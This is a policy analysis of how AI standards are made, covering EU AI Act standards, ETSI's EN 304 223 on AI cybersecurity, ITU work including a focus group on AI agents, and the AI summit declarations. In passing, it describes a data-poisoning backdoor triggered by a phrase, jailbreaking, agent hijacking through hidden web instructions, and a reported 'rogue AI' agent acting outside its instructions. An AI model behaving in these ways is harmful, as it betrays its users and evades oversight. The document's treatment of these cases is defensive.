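Bias in hiring software is an example. Suppose 100 men and 100 women apply for a job, and 60 of the men and 40 of the women are qualified. A tool that selects exactly those 100 qualified applicants makes no errors, but it selects men one and a half times as often as women. Selecting men and women at equal rates, 50 of each, would mean rejecting at least ten qualified men and accepting at least ten unqualified women. Engineers can calculate both error rates and selection rates, but they aren't trained to decide which the law should require to be equal.

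Law professor Ho-Dac (2023) found that neither the proposed Act nor the Commission's draft request for standards explained how standards should deal with fundamental rights. The final Act still requires the remaining risk to be "acceptable" without saying how much risk that is. Setting a limit is a political decision, which a standards committee either makes itself or leaves to the company by prescribing only a procedure. Hallensleben acknowledged that process-focused standards tend to make outcomes harder to enforce.

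Critics have proposed several ways to return these decisions to public institutions. The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research organisation, suggested that the Commission write common specifications for concerns that standards do not cover, and that a benchmarking institute take up questions JTC 21 avoids. BEUC, the European consumer organisation, proposed in *For a standardisation governance act* (2024) that the Commission's internal scrutiny board check new product laws for any delegation of lawmaking to standards bodies. Neither proposal would remove engineers from the process, and common specifications would still need their advice.

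The conference paper *Democratic Deficits in Global AI Governance* accepts that governments can legitimately delegate decisions to experts, as they do with central banks, but objects to corporate dominance and weak public oversight in standard-setting. It says corporate interests make up over half of JTC 21, but this closely matches Corporate Europe Observatory's figure, so it probably isn't independent evidence. The comparison with central banks is still useful because they usually name the people who set interest rates, and many publish minutes of their meetings.

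Relying on company experts would also be a problem if the Commission requested a standard on models that could help a novice make a biological weapon, because many of the people best able to design tests for such models work for the developers. Publishing every draft might be unwise, since detailed tests could help an attacker, but disclosing who employs the drafters would not create that danger.

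### How good are the safeguards?

The Commission can cite more outside participation in AI standards than in most product standards. EU-funded organisations representing consumers, workers, small businesses and the environment all follow JTC 21. ANEC receives about €1.37 million a year and ETUC €366,000 for their work on standards of all kinds. Small Business Standards leads the working group on risk and quality management, ANEC has experts in every working group, and a trade union representative chairs the inclusiveness group. These positions let the organisations influence drafts but not vote on them.

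Anyone can comment during the public enquiry, and the European Parliament or a member state can formally object to a standard after the Commission has cited it. The Commission's review before citation works best where the law is precise. An official can check whether a standard requires event logs, but will struggle to judge whether it allows too much risk when the Act says only that the risk must be acceptable.

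Defenders of standards bodies can also argue that summits are worse because they admit fewer countries and publish no drafts, but the claim about countries is only partly true. Although 28 countries and the EU supported the Bletchley Declaration, fewer than SC 42's roughly 39 participating members, about 60 countries backed the Paris text in 2025 and more than 80 backed the New Delhi text in 2026. Thirty-four countries, all European, vote on JTC 21's standards.

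The claim about drafts is better supported. EN 18286 was open to public comment for 12 weeks, while summit hosts have generally kept their drafts private. But ordinary EU legislation is a fairer comparison, because the standard can shift the burden of proof in a dispute with a regulator, whereas a summit declaration creates no legal duty. Members of the European Parliament put their names to their amendments to the AI Act, and anyone can read them for free, but nobody outside JTC 21 can trace a sentence in a standard to the expert who proposed it.

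On 6 October 2026 the Commission proposed a new regulation on European standardisation to replace the current one (Adach, *Revision of Standardisation Regulation 1025/2012*, 2026). It wants to cut the average time to produce a standard from six years to four and widen participation for smaller firms (The Brussels Times, *EU proposal aims to slash standard-setting time amid innovation pressures*, 2026). The European Parliament and the member states could add a duty to publish experts' employers and consultants' clients, which Anjinho could not impose. They will also have to decide how far to accept the Commission's proposal to open the system to other standards organisations. That could bring in more expertise, but some of those organisations may give consumers and trade unions a smaller role than CEN and CENELEC do.

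## From a UK code of practice to a European standard on AI cybersecurity

In December 2025, ETSI adopted EN 304 223, a standard on AI cybersecurity. The EU recognises ETSI as a European standards organisation, alongside CEN and CENELEC. The adoption came just over ten months after the British government published the code of practice on which the standard is based, far less than the six-year average for European standards. EN 304 223 covers attacks on AI systems, such as stealing a model or tampering with its training data. It contains very little about harm that people could do with a model's help.

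### From the code to the standard

The text began as the UK government's *Code of Practice for the Cyber Security of AI* (2025), a voluntary document based partly on guidelines from Britain's National Cyber Security Centre. Nineteen international partners had endorsed those guidelines. When the government consulted on its plan for the code in 2024, 80% of respondents supported it, though most respondents probably worked in AI security.

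The plan included taking the code to ETSI's committee on securing AI. The UK government (2025) also promised to update its code to match what ETSI published, so companies would not have to choose between two versions.

| Date | Step | Time since the previous date |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 15 May 2024 | Britain opens its consultation | |
| 31 January 2025 | Britain publishes the code | 8½ months |
| 15 April 2025 | ETSI completes a technical specification, TS 104 223 | 2½ months |
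| 8 September 2025 | Public enquiry and vote open on EN 304 223 | Almost 5 months |
| 8 December 2025 | ETSI adopts EN 304 223 | 3 months |
| 30 September 2026 | Deadline for countries to adopt it as a national standard | Almost 10 months |

The ten-month figure leaves out the drafting that Britain had already done. Measured from the start of the consultation, the process took almost 19 months. That is close to the 21 months JTC 21 spent on EN 18286 after approving the project, so part of ETSI's apparent advantage in speed comes from the choice of start date.

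### How ETSI works

ETSI, the European Telecommunications Standards Institute, is a non-profit best known for mobile phone standards. It has more than 900 member organisations from over 60 countries, including companies, universities and governments (ETSI, 2026). Members join directly and send their own staff to committees, whereas at ISO a company has to go through its national standards body. A government department that belongs to ETSI can therefore bring a text to a committee itself. British departments could still do this after the UK left the EU, because ETSI is not an EU institution.

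Starting a project is also easier at ETSI than at ISO, which ballots its member countries first. According to ETSI's list of project milestones, the technical group decides whether to take on a project unless the EU has requested it, in which case the national standards bodies decide. One ETSI committee's *TM work item form* requires a named person to lead the drafting and at least four supporting members.

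An ETSI committee can approve a technical specification without a national ballot. It normally decides by consensus. If members can't agree, they vote, and 71% of the weighted votes must be in favour. Larger companies pay higher fees and have more votes, whereas ISO gives each country one vote.

A European standard needs wider approval than a specification. Europe's national standards bodies consult people in their countries and then vote, with larger countries' votes counting for more. For EN 304 223, ETSI combined the consultation and the vote into one three-month period. TelecomTV's *ETSI releases world-leading standard for securing AI*, a copy of ETSI's announcement, presents the national vote as giving the standard "a broader international scope". The scope is broader than the specification's, but the bodies that voted were European.

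### A text that hardly changed

ETSI started from a finished UK government draft, which saved it most of the writing. British officials had already used "shall" for requirements and "should" for recommendations, as standards bodies do, and had cited existing security guidance under most of the principles. They also supplied an implementation guide, which ETSI published in May 2025.

ETSI (2025) counted 72 items, grouped under 13 principles, in its specification, *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025). The British code and the European standard also have 72, in the same order and nearly the same words. However, the specification listed 21 outside documents as necessary for applying it, including frameworks from Google, Cisco and OpenAI, while the European standard, which has the same title, lists them only as useful reading. This change matters legally because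 a company can meet the standard without following another company's framework.

The European standard also contains some drafting errors. Its definition of end-users still mentions "the voluntary Code", and its definition of "affected entities" covers people who are "not directly affected" by AI systems, where the drafters presumably meant "indirectly affected". ETSI adopted the standard on the day the vote closed, so the enquiry had little chance to change the text. The errors are small, but they suggest that few people read the draft closely or that ETSI did not want to reopen it.

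### What the standard requires

The standard divides its provisions among five stages of a system's life. Of the 72, 49 contain a requirement and 23 contain only recommendations.

| Stage | Provisions | Examples |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Design | 26 | Train staff in AI security, analyse threats, and limit the system's access to other systems |
| Development | 31 | Keep an inventory of models and data, record where public training data came from, and test security before release |
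| Deployment | 5 | Tell users how the system will use their data and where it is likely to fail |
| Maintenance | 8 | Supply security updates, and log what the system and its users do |
| End of life | 2 | Securely delete data and settings |

Most provisions apply to developers, who create or adapt a model, or to system operators, who run it in their own infrastructure. Others apply to data custodians, who control the data. A frontier developer that offers its own chatbot would hold all three roles. A bank that uses the same model through the developer's interface would be an operator and have to rerun evaluations before using it.

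### Protection against poisoned training data

Data poisoning means planting malicious material in training data to change how a model behaves. For example, an attacker could edit pages on a public programming forum so that a model trained on them writes insecure code whenever a prompt contains a certain phrase. A developer that uses those pages might not notice, since the model would otherwise behave normally.

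Under EN 304 223, the developer must analyse threats to its system, and the analysis should cover poisoning. The developer must check and clean its data, and must do so again when it revises the model in response to user feedback or continuous learning. Poisoned data is usually discovered after training, if at all, so the developer must also record how it obtained public data, where the data came from and how the model uses it. The record should include at least the source, such as the web address of each page, and the date and time of collection.

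Suppose the forum announces that an attacker altered certain pages between 3 and 10 June. A developer that collected those pages in May can rule out this attack. If its log instead shows a collection date of 5 June, the developer can identify the affected datasets and models, test the models for the trigger phrase, and retrain them or return to an earlier version.

ETSI's *Guide to Cyber Security for AI Models and Systems* (2025) describes evidence that different organisations could keep. A company offering a large language model would record which scraping tool it used, when it collected the data and what poisoning risks it found. The developer of an open model that accepts data from volunteers would require a web address and timestamp with every contribution. A fraud-detection firm would also keep contact details for its commercial data suppliers. An auditor could pick pages from the training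 data and ask for their records, then pick a web address and ask which models had used it.

Good records do not show that a model has not been poisoned. The standard does not specify how much data a developer must check or what share of attacks its checks must catch. It only recommends recording the web address and date, so a developer that had written down "web crawl, spring 2025" could argue that it had met the requirement, even though it could not tell whether the forum attack had affected its model.

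### Why it was quick, and who had less say

Work on the standard moved quickly between January and April 2025, mostly because of the British draft. One sponsor had already settled the draft's scope and structure, and ETSI's committee had no competing text to reconcile with it. Engineers had also been keeping inventories, restricting access and fixing vulnerabilities for decades, so much of the work was applying familiar security measures to models and training data.

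A narrow subject and established practice were not enough on their own. JTC 21's *Cybersecurity specifications for AI Systems*, a draft for the EU AI Act, covers many of the same attacks, including data poisoning, yet it needed a comprehensive rewrite. The Commission checks it against the Act because it is meant to become a harmonised standard. ETSI's text did not have to pass that check, so it could let operators choose controls according to their "corporate risk tolerance", which probably made it easier to agree on.

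The drawback was that most participants arrived after the main choices had been made in London. Anyone could answer the British consultation or comment during the European enquiry, and ETSI's members outside Europe could work on the text in committee. But the number and order of the provisions never changed, so it is hard to see what these later participants contributed. If an African government wanted different priorities, its best chance was to answer the British consultation in the summer of 2024, but it had no particular reason to be following that process.

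This seems a minor drawback for a standard on cybersecurity, since developers, customers and governments nearly all want to keep attackers out. ETSI is also more open than ISO or CEN in that anyone can download its standards for free.

### Legal force and use outside Europe

EN 304 223 does not give companies a presumption of conformity with the AI Act, because the Commission has not cited it under the Act. Its entry in the Estonian standards catalogue lists "None" under directives or regulations. European countries still had to adopt the same text as a national standard, although companies are not obliged to follow it. Estonia's edition took effect on 31 December 2025, and Slovenia published its edition a week later.

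There is little sign so far that governments outside Europe have put the standard into law. ETSI (2025) told the ITU's security study group about the vote, but that did not make the text an ITU Recommendation. ETSI refers readers to a separate document, TS 104 216, for guidance on how to check an AI system against the standard.

The AI cybersecurity provisions could still gain legal force, as parts of an earlier British code did. In October 2018 Britain published a code for the security of internet-connected consumer products, such as cameras and toys. ETSI turned it into a specification in February 2019 and a European standard, EN 303 645, in June 2020. Singapore then used the standard in a labelling scheme. In April 2024, five and a half years after publishing the code, Britain made three of the code's main ideas compulsory, including a ban on universal default passwords.

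Checking compliance with some provisions of the AI standard is about as easy as checking whether a camera has a default password. Developers must publish a policy for reporting vulnerabilities. They must also release cryptographic hashes, which let users check whether anyone has altered a file, for the model components they share. Legislators could adopt these two provisions almost unchanged, but they would have to add detail to the duty to put "proportionate protections" around confidential model weights before a regulator could enforce it.

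### Could the same route work for dangerous capabilities?

A developer whose model could help a novice make a biological weapon would get little direction from EN 304 223. The developer would have to test the model as part of a security assessment before release, but the standard does not require a test for biological capabilities, set a pass mark or specify when to hold a model back. The most relevant test is in ETSI's guide, which suggests that companies offering large language models check for jailbreaking, the use of tricks to get a model to ignore its safeguards. The duty to protect confidential weights would also matter, because anyone who stole them could remove the safeguards. No authority would check whether the developer had done any of this, though a customer who asked for test results might notice if it had not.

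The British government treated AI cybersecurity and AI safety separately from the start. A minister told Parliament that "highly targeted legislation" would deal with the most powerful AI systems. ETSI has announced a follow-up report on generative AI, but lists topics such as deepfakes, misinformation and copyright.

A government could still draft a text on dangerous capabilities and take it to ETSI, much as the American agency NIST has offered its drafts to standards bodies. The text could include some fairly uncontroversial requirements for developers, such as recording how they tested a model, giving independent testers enough access, and repeating the tests after a major update. A committee might approve a specification on these points within months and revise it as methods improved, without waiting for a national ballot each time.

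The harder parts are deciding how to measure the help a model gives an attacker and how much help is too much. Britain's security code drew on guidance that many organisations already accepted, whereas experts still disagree about what a biological test shows. A sponsor could write one method into a draft, but that would not settle the disagreement. Developers benefit from better security because it protects their own property, but a strict capability limit could stop them from selling a product. The largest companies would have the most votes if ETSI's committee failed to agree.

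A sponsor could avoid the disagreement by letting each company set its own limit, as EN 304 223 lets operators set their own risk tolerance. ETSI could probably publish such a text quickly, but, like ISO/IEC 42001, it would let two developers with equally dangerous models reach opposite decisions about release. The ETSI route looks more useful for a shared format for reporting tests, which would let governments compare results while they still disagreed about the limit.

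## The International Telecommunication Union and standards made by states

Governments make the final decisions at the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), where each of the 194 member states has one vote and companies have none. A company can join as a "sector member", which lets it propose standards, send engineers to meetings and help write drafts. Companies can therefore take part more directly than at ISO, but they have less formal power than at ETSI, where they can vote.

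Member states meet every four years at a Plenipotentiary Conference, which elects the ITU's leaders and passes resolutions on its work. A separate assembly, also held every four years, chooses the subjects for technical standards. Study groups of officials and company engineers then write the standards, which the ITU calls Recommendations.

### What states have asked the ITU to do about AI

The ITU passed its first resolution specifically on AI in October 2022, according to Global Partners Digital's *Key takeaways from the 2022 ITU Plenipotentiary*. ChatGPT came out less than two months later. Under Resolution 214, published as ITU's *Artificial intelligence technologies and telecommunications/information and communication technologies* (2022), the organisation is to continue its work on AI related to telecommunications, particularly AI that makes networks more efficient, and to encourage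 the kind of networks AI services need. The resolution also notes that UNESCO, the OECD and the joint committee of ISO and IEC already work on AI standards and principles. It does not cover tests for dangerous capabilities or conditions for releasing a model.

Two years later, the standards assembly added some detail in ITU's *Resolution 101* (2024), which instructs study groups to cover subjects such as security and reliability when they apply AI to networks. Some Asian countries proposed a more ambitious resolution, probably for the same assembly. APT's *New Res (AI)*, from the Asia-Pacific Telecommunity, lists their joint proposal to "ensure Artificial Intelligence safety and trustworthiness" in telecommunications, led by a Chinese representative with help from India, Malaysia and Iran. The adopted resolution mentions trustworthiness but gives study groups no instruction on safety.

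The limit to telecommunications is fairly loose, because the resolutions also cover "information and communication technologies", which could include almost any software. In March 2025 the ITU adopted Recommendation F.748.44 on benchmarking foundation models, large models that developers adapt for many uses. Many of its other AI projects are closer to its traditional work, such as running 5G networks and measuring the quality of phone calls. ITU's *REPORT ON PP RESOLUTION 214 (BUCHAREST, 2022)* (2026) counts more than 470 AI standards and related publications, including unfinished ones.

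### The November 2026 conference

Resolution 214 came up for revision at the Plenipotentiary Conference in Doha, from 9 to 27 November 2026. Governments submitted six proposals to change it, four of them from groups of countries. Joint proposals make sense because every state has one vote, and countries often settle their positions well beforehand. EU governments approved theirs in June, according to the Council of the EU's *ITU's plenipotentiærkonference 2026* (2026).

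The United States submitted the most drastic proposal. It would have replaced "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence", removed references to shared concerns, and prohibited ITU work that supports AI governance, regulation or ethics, according to *Maintaining the ITU “Artificial Intelligence” Resolution*, a CircleID post by the telecoms consultant Anthony Rutkowski. Rutkowski described the other five proposals as modest.

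It is unclear how much of the American proposal survived. The closing announcement, which Gibson (2026), in *Governments strengthen global cooperation on digital technologies*, reproduces in large part, lists three aims for AI:

- promote secure use of AI and make sure that different systems can work together;
- support international AI standards that make networks more efficient and resilient;
- help developing countries build the skills to benefit from AI.

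Arete News' *ITU expands global digital agenda from AI to lunar communications* (2026) describes this as an expansion of the ITU's work on AI, but the announced aims do not include governance, regulation or ethics. The American proposal may have partly succeeded, or the announcement may be too short to cover everything.

The conference's Final Acts would settle the question. Of the 179 states that attended, 158 signed them, according to CircleID's *ITU Sets Four-Year Priorities for Network Resilience, Connectivity and AI Standards*. The ITU initially gave only authorised users access to the provisional text, so people outside the ITU cannot yet check what their governments agreed about AI. The ITU published the 2022 Final Acts, so it will probably publish these too.

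### The focus group on AI agents

On 9 July 2026 the ITU launched a Focus Group on Trust and Identity for Humans and Agentic AI. The group aims to establish how people and computer systems can identify an AI agent and tell whether it will behave as expected, and how people can keep control of it.

Suppose a company lets its purchasing agent spend up to €5,000 per order. With a shared identity scheme, a supplier's computer could check which company the agent represents, see the limit and refuse an order for €50,000. The scheme would not show whether someone had hijacked the agent by hiding malicious instructions on a web page. A hijacked agent could still use valid credentials to place ten unwanted orders of €5,000 each. The group therefore treats trustworthiness and identity as separate problems.

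The ITU has a good record on identity. Its X.509 standard, first published in 1988, defines the digital certificates that browsers use to check websites' identities. Study Group 17, which maintains X.509, will receive the focus group's results. Identity checks have limits, though, since a fraudulent shop can obtain a valid certificate.

An identity scheme would also depend on agents presenting their credentials. Arete News reported that OpenAI had notified the UN trade agency UNCTAD of activity that targeted its system more than 16,000 times, in what the outlet called a "rogue AI" incident. Credentials might help an organisation trace such activity to a developer, but an agent acting outside its instructions might not present them. Websites would have to refuse agents without credentials, which would also shut out harmless ones until most developers had joined the scheme.

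Davison (2026), in *New ITU initiative to build trust in AI behaviour and identity*, lists six planned outputs:

- common terms and definitions;
- designs for systems that identify agents and let them find and work with each other;
- frameworks for judging trustworthiness over an agent's whole life;
- ways for different digital identity schemes to work together;
- security criteria and benchmarks for continuously assessing agents;
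- a plan for dividing further standards work among expert groups.

The benchmarks matter most for safety because they could give buyers and regulators a common way to compare agents. They may also be the hardest to agree on, because test results are less conclusive than a check of whether a certificate is valid. An agent that behaves well in a thousand tests may still behave badly in a situation that nobody tested.

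Any interested expert can join the group, including specialists in law and policy. It planned to meet first in Paris in November 2026 and then in Geneva in January 2027, but the launch announcement gave no date for a final report. *Can the United Nations Bring the World Together on AI?* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) lists Huawei, China Mobile, the French defence and technology company Thales, and the French and South Korean governments among the backers of the ITU's new focus groups.

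### From a focus group's report to a standard

A focus group gathers experts "before any formal standard exists" (Constantin, 2026, *UN's digital agency launches an initiative to make AI agents trustworthy*). It can publish a report with definitions and tests, but it cannot approve a Recommendation. Study Group 17 would have to decide which parts of the report deserve a project. Its members would then draft a text and submit it for approval, and a single state could block approval of any text with regulatory implications.

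The arrangement makes it easy to bring in outsiders early, but their influence may not last. A human rights lawyer could help write the focus group's report but would have no right to take part when Study Group 17 turned it into a standard, unless she joined a national delegation or a member organisation. A government that disliked the report could wait and object at that stage.

It can also take years to get from a focus group to a standard. The ITU's focus group on AI for health ran from 2018 to 2023. But the ITU can start on a standard before a focus group finishes. Study Group 17 was working on threats to AI agents and on managing their identities in March 2026, four months before the new focus group began.

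### How states use standards to gain influence

A government may want its country's technology in an international standard so that its companies can sell abroad without redesigning their products. Companies may also earn royalties if others must use their patented technology to follow the standard. A standard can also spread policies, particularly in countries that lack the staff to write their own.

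This problem drew wider attention in December 2019, when the Financial Times reported, from leaked documents, that ZTE, Dahua, China Telecom and other Chinese companies were proposing ITU standards for facial recognition and video surveillance. Developing countries often turn ITU standards into policy, so the proposals could have shaped how police in those countries used cameras. Human rights advocates objected that the drafts went beyond technical specifications by recommending uses for the technology.

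The companies had followed the rules, and any other member could have submitted a competing draft. Many Western firms preferred to write standards in industry-led bodies, which left fewer people at the ITU to object. A technical text can pass without a vote if it draws no substantive comments. Arnaud Taddei, who chairs Study Group 17 and works for the American company Broadcom, complained in July 2026 that Western executives no longer knew what the ITU was. Stokel-Walker quotes him as saying that the Chinese "have planned it, they have organized themselves."

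Wang (2026), in *我国牵头制定78项人工智能国际标准*, reports an official announcement that China leads 78 international AI standards. Of these, 29 cover general subjects such as data governance and safety, and 49 cover particular industries or uses, such as manufacturing and smart cities. Wang mentions ISO and IEC but not the ITU. China has nearly 400 registered experts in ISO and IEC's AI work, according to Economic Daily's *我国已牵头制定78项人工智能国际标准* (2026).

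It is easy to read too much into the figure of 78, which includes standards still in development. A country leads a project by proposing it or supplying the editor, but other countries still vote on the result. Much of the work officials described, such as standards for city data, eye tracking and emotion recognition, has little to do with catastrophic risk. According to a Chinese official, EU bodies have adopted the standard from one project on data quality. However, the Commission has not cited it under the AI Act.

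China's influence over the testing of frontier models may matter more than the total. The state-backed China Academy of Information and Communications Technology leads the effort to turn F.748.44, the benchmarking Recommendation, into a working test system. Chinese officials also plan new ITU proposals on testing robots and groups of agents that work together. If other governments adopted these tests, Chinese experts would have done much to decide what counts as a good result. American and European experts could contribute too, but they would need to start attending.

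In June 2026, South Korea won approval for 14 new projects on AI, 6G security and digital identity at a ten-day meeting of the ITU's Study Group 17, according to Telecompaper's *Korea advances AI and 6G security standards at ITU-T meeting*. This approval only allows drafting to begin, but whoever starts a project has a good chance of writing the first version, which later participants usually amend instead of replacing.

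The United States has been more hostile to the ITU's role in AI. *America's AI Action Plan*, which the White House published in July 2025, named the ITU among international bodies that had proposed AI governance frameworks. It said that too many of these efforts favoured burdensome regulation or vague codes of conduct, or had come under the influence of Chinese companies trying to shape standards for facial recognition and surveillance. When the UN General Assembly later approved a scientific panel on AI by 117 votes to 2, the United States voted against it, and an American representative said that AI governance was "not a matter for the U.N. to dictate", according to Broadband Breakfast's *UN Approves Scientific Panel on Impact of AI, U.S. Votes 'No'*.

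The United States has nevertheless remained involved in the ITU. Its secretary-general, Doreen Bogdan-Martin, is American, and member states re-elected her in Doha with 164 of 173 votes (Pham, 2026, *ITU re-elects Doreen Bogdan-Martin for second term as secretary-general*). The American proposal on Resolution 214 would have kept the ITU out of AI governance while leaving ISO and IEC, whose AI committee has an American chair, free to continue. Limiting the ITU would therefore shift work to a forum where the United States has more influence.

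### Should every country have a vote on AI safety?

The best argument for using the ITU is that it includes nearly every country. A dangerous model could harm people in countries with no AI industry, and at the ITU those countries have the same vote as the United States. SC 42 is far smaller, and ISO's president said in 2025 that a third of its membership came from developing countries. ITU Recommendations are also free to download, and the organisation trains people to use them. In 2025 it ran workshops on AI standards in Asia and the Pacific for 253 participants from 16 countries.

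Supporters also argue that technical standards are more realistic than a treaty. Bilel Jamoussi, deputy director of the ITU's standardisation bureau, called them the most practical starting point for cooperation. His colleague Tomas Lamanauskas thought binding global frameworks were essentially unachievable in the current political climate.

But equal votes do not give countries equal influence. A few countries host almost all frontier developers, and a safety standard that those countries rejected would probably do little to change how the companies release models. The ITU could avoid this by seeking every government's agreement, but then any one of them could hold out for a weaker text. Annalena Baerbock, who presided over the UN General Assembly, called agreement among its 193 members "almost impossible".

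Governments also disagree about what makes a model safe. China's chatbot requirements treat answers that undermine the political system as unacceptable. A coalition of governments that restrict speech could try to put a similar test into an ITU standard. The same could happen at ISO, but some ISO members are private standards bodies that can disagree with their governments.

Every government has a vote at the ITU, but other groups affected by its decisions do not. At the 2022 Plenipotentiary Conference, states rejected proposals to open discussions on internet policy to more participants. In 2026 the ITU helped launch a commission on AI that included heads of state and executives from Nvidia, Amazon, Microsoft and ZTE, but no civil society groups or academics, as the signatories of an open letter complained.

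The case for using the ITU is stronger for agent identity than for limits on dangerous models. An identity scheme becomes more useful with each country that recognises it, much as a telephone network does, so it needs a forum that almost every country belongs to. A limit on biological capabilities needs the cooperation of a handful of countries first, and they could negotiate it among themselves. Other countries would then have no vote on a risk they share, but a universal text wouldn't protect them if no frontier developer followed it.

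For now, the ITU's work would hardly affect a developer about to release a model that could help a novice make a biological weapon. The developer could use F.748.44 to organise its tests, but the Recommendation is voluntary. The planned work on identity might help investigators find out who operated an agent after an attack. Neither would require the developer to withhold the model, and no one at the ITU would check whether the developer had done so.

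### A declaration by the standards bodies

ISO, IEC and the ITU divide the work among themselves, sometimes write standards together, and hold an annual summit on AI standards. They held the first in New Delhi in October 2024. At the second, in Seoul on 2 and 3 December 2025, they issued the Seoul Statement. The ITU's *Outcome of the International AI Standards Summit 2025* (2026) gives a final attendance of about 270 people from 49 countries, somewhat below the figure ISO announced on the opening day.

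The statement is a declaration, so it did not have to go through the ballots and comment periods that the three bodies use for standards. That probably made it quicker to issue, but it also leaves committees free to ignore the statement. ISO's leaders can promise to consider human rights, for example, but national members and their experts decide what goes into each standard.

The table lists the four commitments beside the closest work the ITU has reported since. The ITU does not present any of this work as a result of the statement.

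| Commitment | Closest work since December 2025 |
| --- | --- |
| Include social as well as technical questions in standards | A focus group on AI agents that admits specialists in law and policy |
| Deepen understanding of how standards and human rights affect each other | A joint statement on children's rights and AI, published in January 2026 with UNICEF and others |
| Strengthen an inclusive community that develops and uses standards | Open membership of the same focus group |
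| Work with companies to build skills, with standards as a basis | Plans for school AI clubs in five African countries, with Google's charitable arm |

The list is rather thin. The statement on children's rights is another declaration, and its drafters may well have started work on it before the summit. School clubs could be worthwhile, but they teach children about AI and robotics, which is quite different from helping a country's experts negotiate a standard. The focus group is the most substantial item, although it had only just begun work by the end of 2026.

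The bodies' most concrete joint product, the AI Standards Exchange Database, came before the Seoul Statement. The ITU launched it in July 2025 with ISO, IEC, the engineering association IEEE and other partners, in response to a September 2024 UN agreement on digital policy. Users can search for published and planned standards by industry and subject. The database had more than 700 entries at launch, according to Digital Watch's *High-level AI Standards panel* (2025), and more than 800 by March 2026. Its organisers promised training material for 2026.

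At the database's launch, Amandeep Singh Gill, the UN's technology envoy, said that governments and companies struggle to find their way through so many standards, some of which may overlap or be unsuitable. The database helps by letting users search several organisations' catalogues at once, for example when an official wants a standard on AI in health care. The official still has to judge whether two standards conflict and which is better. More entries don't make that easier, and the organisations that supply them have little incentive to mark their own standards as redundant.

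Gill also said that the usual standards development process was "not fit for purpose" for AI. None of the four Seoul commitments deals with speed, and ISO and IEC's new project deadlines seem no stricter for SC 42 than the old ones. The human rights commitment would also need a change in procedure to have much effect. The bodies could, for instance, require a human rights review before a committee starts work on a subject such as facial recognition, while the project's scope is still easy to change.

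## The AI summits and their declarations, 2023 to 2026

Governments had already published declarations at three of their own AI summits when ISO, IEC and the ITU issued their Seoul Statement in December 2025, and they published a fourth in New Delhi in February 2026. About three times as many governments endorsed the fourth declaration as the first, but most of the language on catastrophic risk was gone.

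| Summit | Date | Endorsed by | Words from the text |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Bletchley Park | 1–2 November 2023 | 28 countries and the EU | "serious, even catastrophic, harm" |
| Seoul | 21–22 May 2024 | Leaders' text: 10 countries and the EU. Ministers' text: 27 and the EU | Safety, innovation and inclusivity as "inter-related goals" |
| Paris | 10–11 February 2025 | 58 countries | "open, inclusive, transparent, ethical, safe, secure and trustworthy" |
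| New Delhi | 16–20 February 2026 | More than 80 countries | "secure, trustworthy and robust AI" |

The counts for Paris and for the ministers in Seoul come from EA Crux Project's *International AI Safety Summits*.

### Bletchley Park, November 2023

Britain invited ministers from 27 other countries and the EU. The guests included the United States, China and three African countries (Kenya, Nigeria and Rwanda), and all of them endorsed the Bletchley Declaration, according to *The Future of the AI Summit Series* (Velasco, Martinet and colleagues, 2025). The declaration was the first international one on the safety of advanced AI.

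According to CFG, a European think tank, the governments agreed that "particular safety risks arise at the 'frontier' of AI" and singled out biotechnology and cybersecurity. They affirmed that developers of unusually powerful systems have a "particularly strong responsibility" for ensuring their safety, including through safety tests. They also referred to the value of cooperating on "common principles and codes of conduct", but did not mention technical standards.

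On the second day, a smaller group of leaders, with none from China, met the heads of AI companies. They agreed in a separate statement that governments should help test the most capable models before and after release.

### Seoul, May 2024

South Korea and Britain jointly organised the second summit less than seven months later. The leaders met by video and the ministers in person. The leaders set innovation and inclusivity as goals alongside safety, and called for countries' AI rules to be compatible.

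The ministers described the dangers more specifically than the Bletchley Declaration had. They wrote that a model could pose a severe risk if it gave meaningful help to non-state groups seeking chemical or biological weapons. They also planned to work on thresholds, the levels at which risks would be severe without safeguards, and hoped to have proposals before the next summit, in France. China, which had endorsed the declaration, did not endorse the ministers' statement. Sixteen companies separately promised to publish safety frameworks.

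### Paris, February 2025

France renamed the event the AI Action Summit, planned for more than 90 countries, and added working groups on subjects such as jobs and culture. The declaration dealt mainly with access to AI, competition, work and energy use. Governments commended the earlier summits for their work on safety and "noted" the companies' promises, but they did not commit to testing frontier models and left out the thresholds.

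The United States and Britain refused to endorse the text. The American vice-president, JD Vance, warned in Paris that too much regulation could kill the AI industry. The British government complained that the text offered too little practical clarity on global governance and did not deal properly with national security. France would have had trouble satisfying both countries, because stronger language on security risks might have persuaded Britain to sign but given the United States another reason to refuse.

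### New Delhi, February 2026

India's AI Impact Summit was the first in the series held in a developing country, and tens of thousands of people attended, according to The Daily Tribune's *Global summit calls for ‘secure, trustworthy and robust AI’*. Much of the discussion was about uses of AI such as drug discovery and translation, and about job losses, online abuse and data centres' electricity use.

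This time the United States endorsed the declaration. The governments described trustworthy AI as a foundation for "maximising societal and economic benefits", treating safety mainly as a condition for wider use. They favoured voluntary, industry-led measures and took note of the Trusted AI Commons, a shared collection of tools, benchmarks and good practice. They could use those benchmarks to test models but did not promise to.

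### What a developer would have to do

None of the four declarations would impose a legal duty on a developer whose model could help a novice make a biological weapon. A critic could fairly cite the Bletchley Declaration if the developer had skipped safety testing. The critic would have little to quote if the developer had run one weak test and released the model anyway, because the governments named no test, set no pass mark and did not say who should see the results.

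The ministers in Seoul described almost exactly this danger but postponed setting the threshold. The Paris and New Delhi texts would help a critic even less. None of the declarations made anyone responsible for noticing a lapse, though some of the government institutes that test models might notice one if the developer had given them access.

### Which announcements governments carried out

At Bletchley, governments also commissioned a continuing scientific review of the risks of advanced AI, now called the International AI Safety Report. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio chairs it, about 100 experts contribute, and an advisory panel has members from around 30 countries, the UN, the EU and the OECD. The report summarises the evidence but does not recommend policies, so it does not set out when a developer should hold back a model. It does give officials from countries without a testing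 institute the same account of the risks that officials in London or Washington have.

| Announced at | Promise | Outcome by December 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Bletchley | A scientific report on advanced AI | Interim version in May 2024, full editions in January 2025 and February 2026 |
| Bletchley | Government AI safety institutes in Britain and the United States | Both opened, and both changed their names in 2025 |
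| Seoul | Cooperation among such institutes | A network first met in November 2024 |
| Seoul | Work towards shared thresholds for severe risk | No common thresholds |
| Paris | A foundation for public-interest AI, Current AI | Launched with $400 million towards a goal of $2.5 billion |
| New Delhi | A fifth summit in Geneva | Date, theme and budget fixed |

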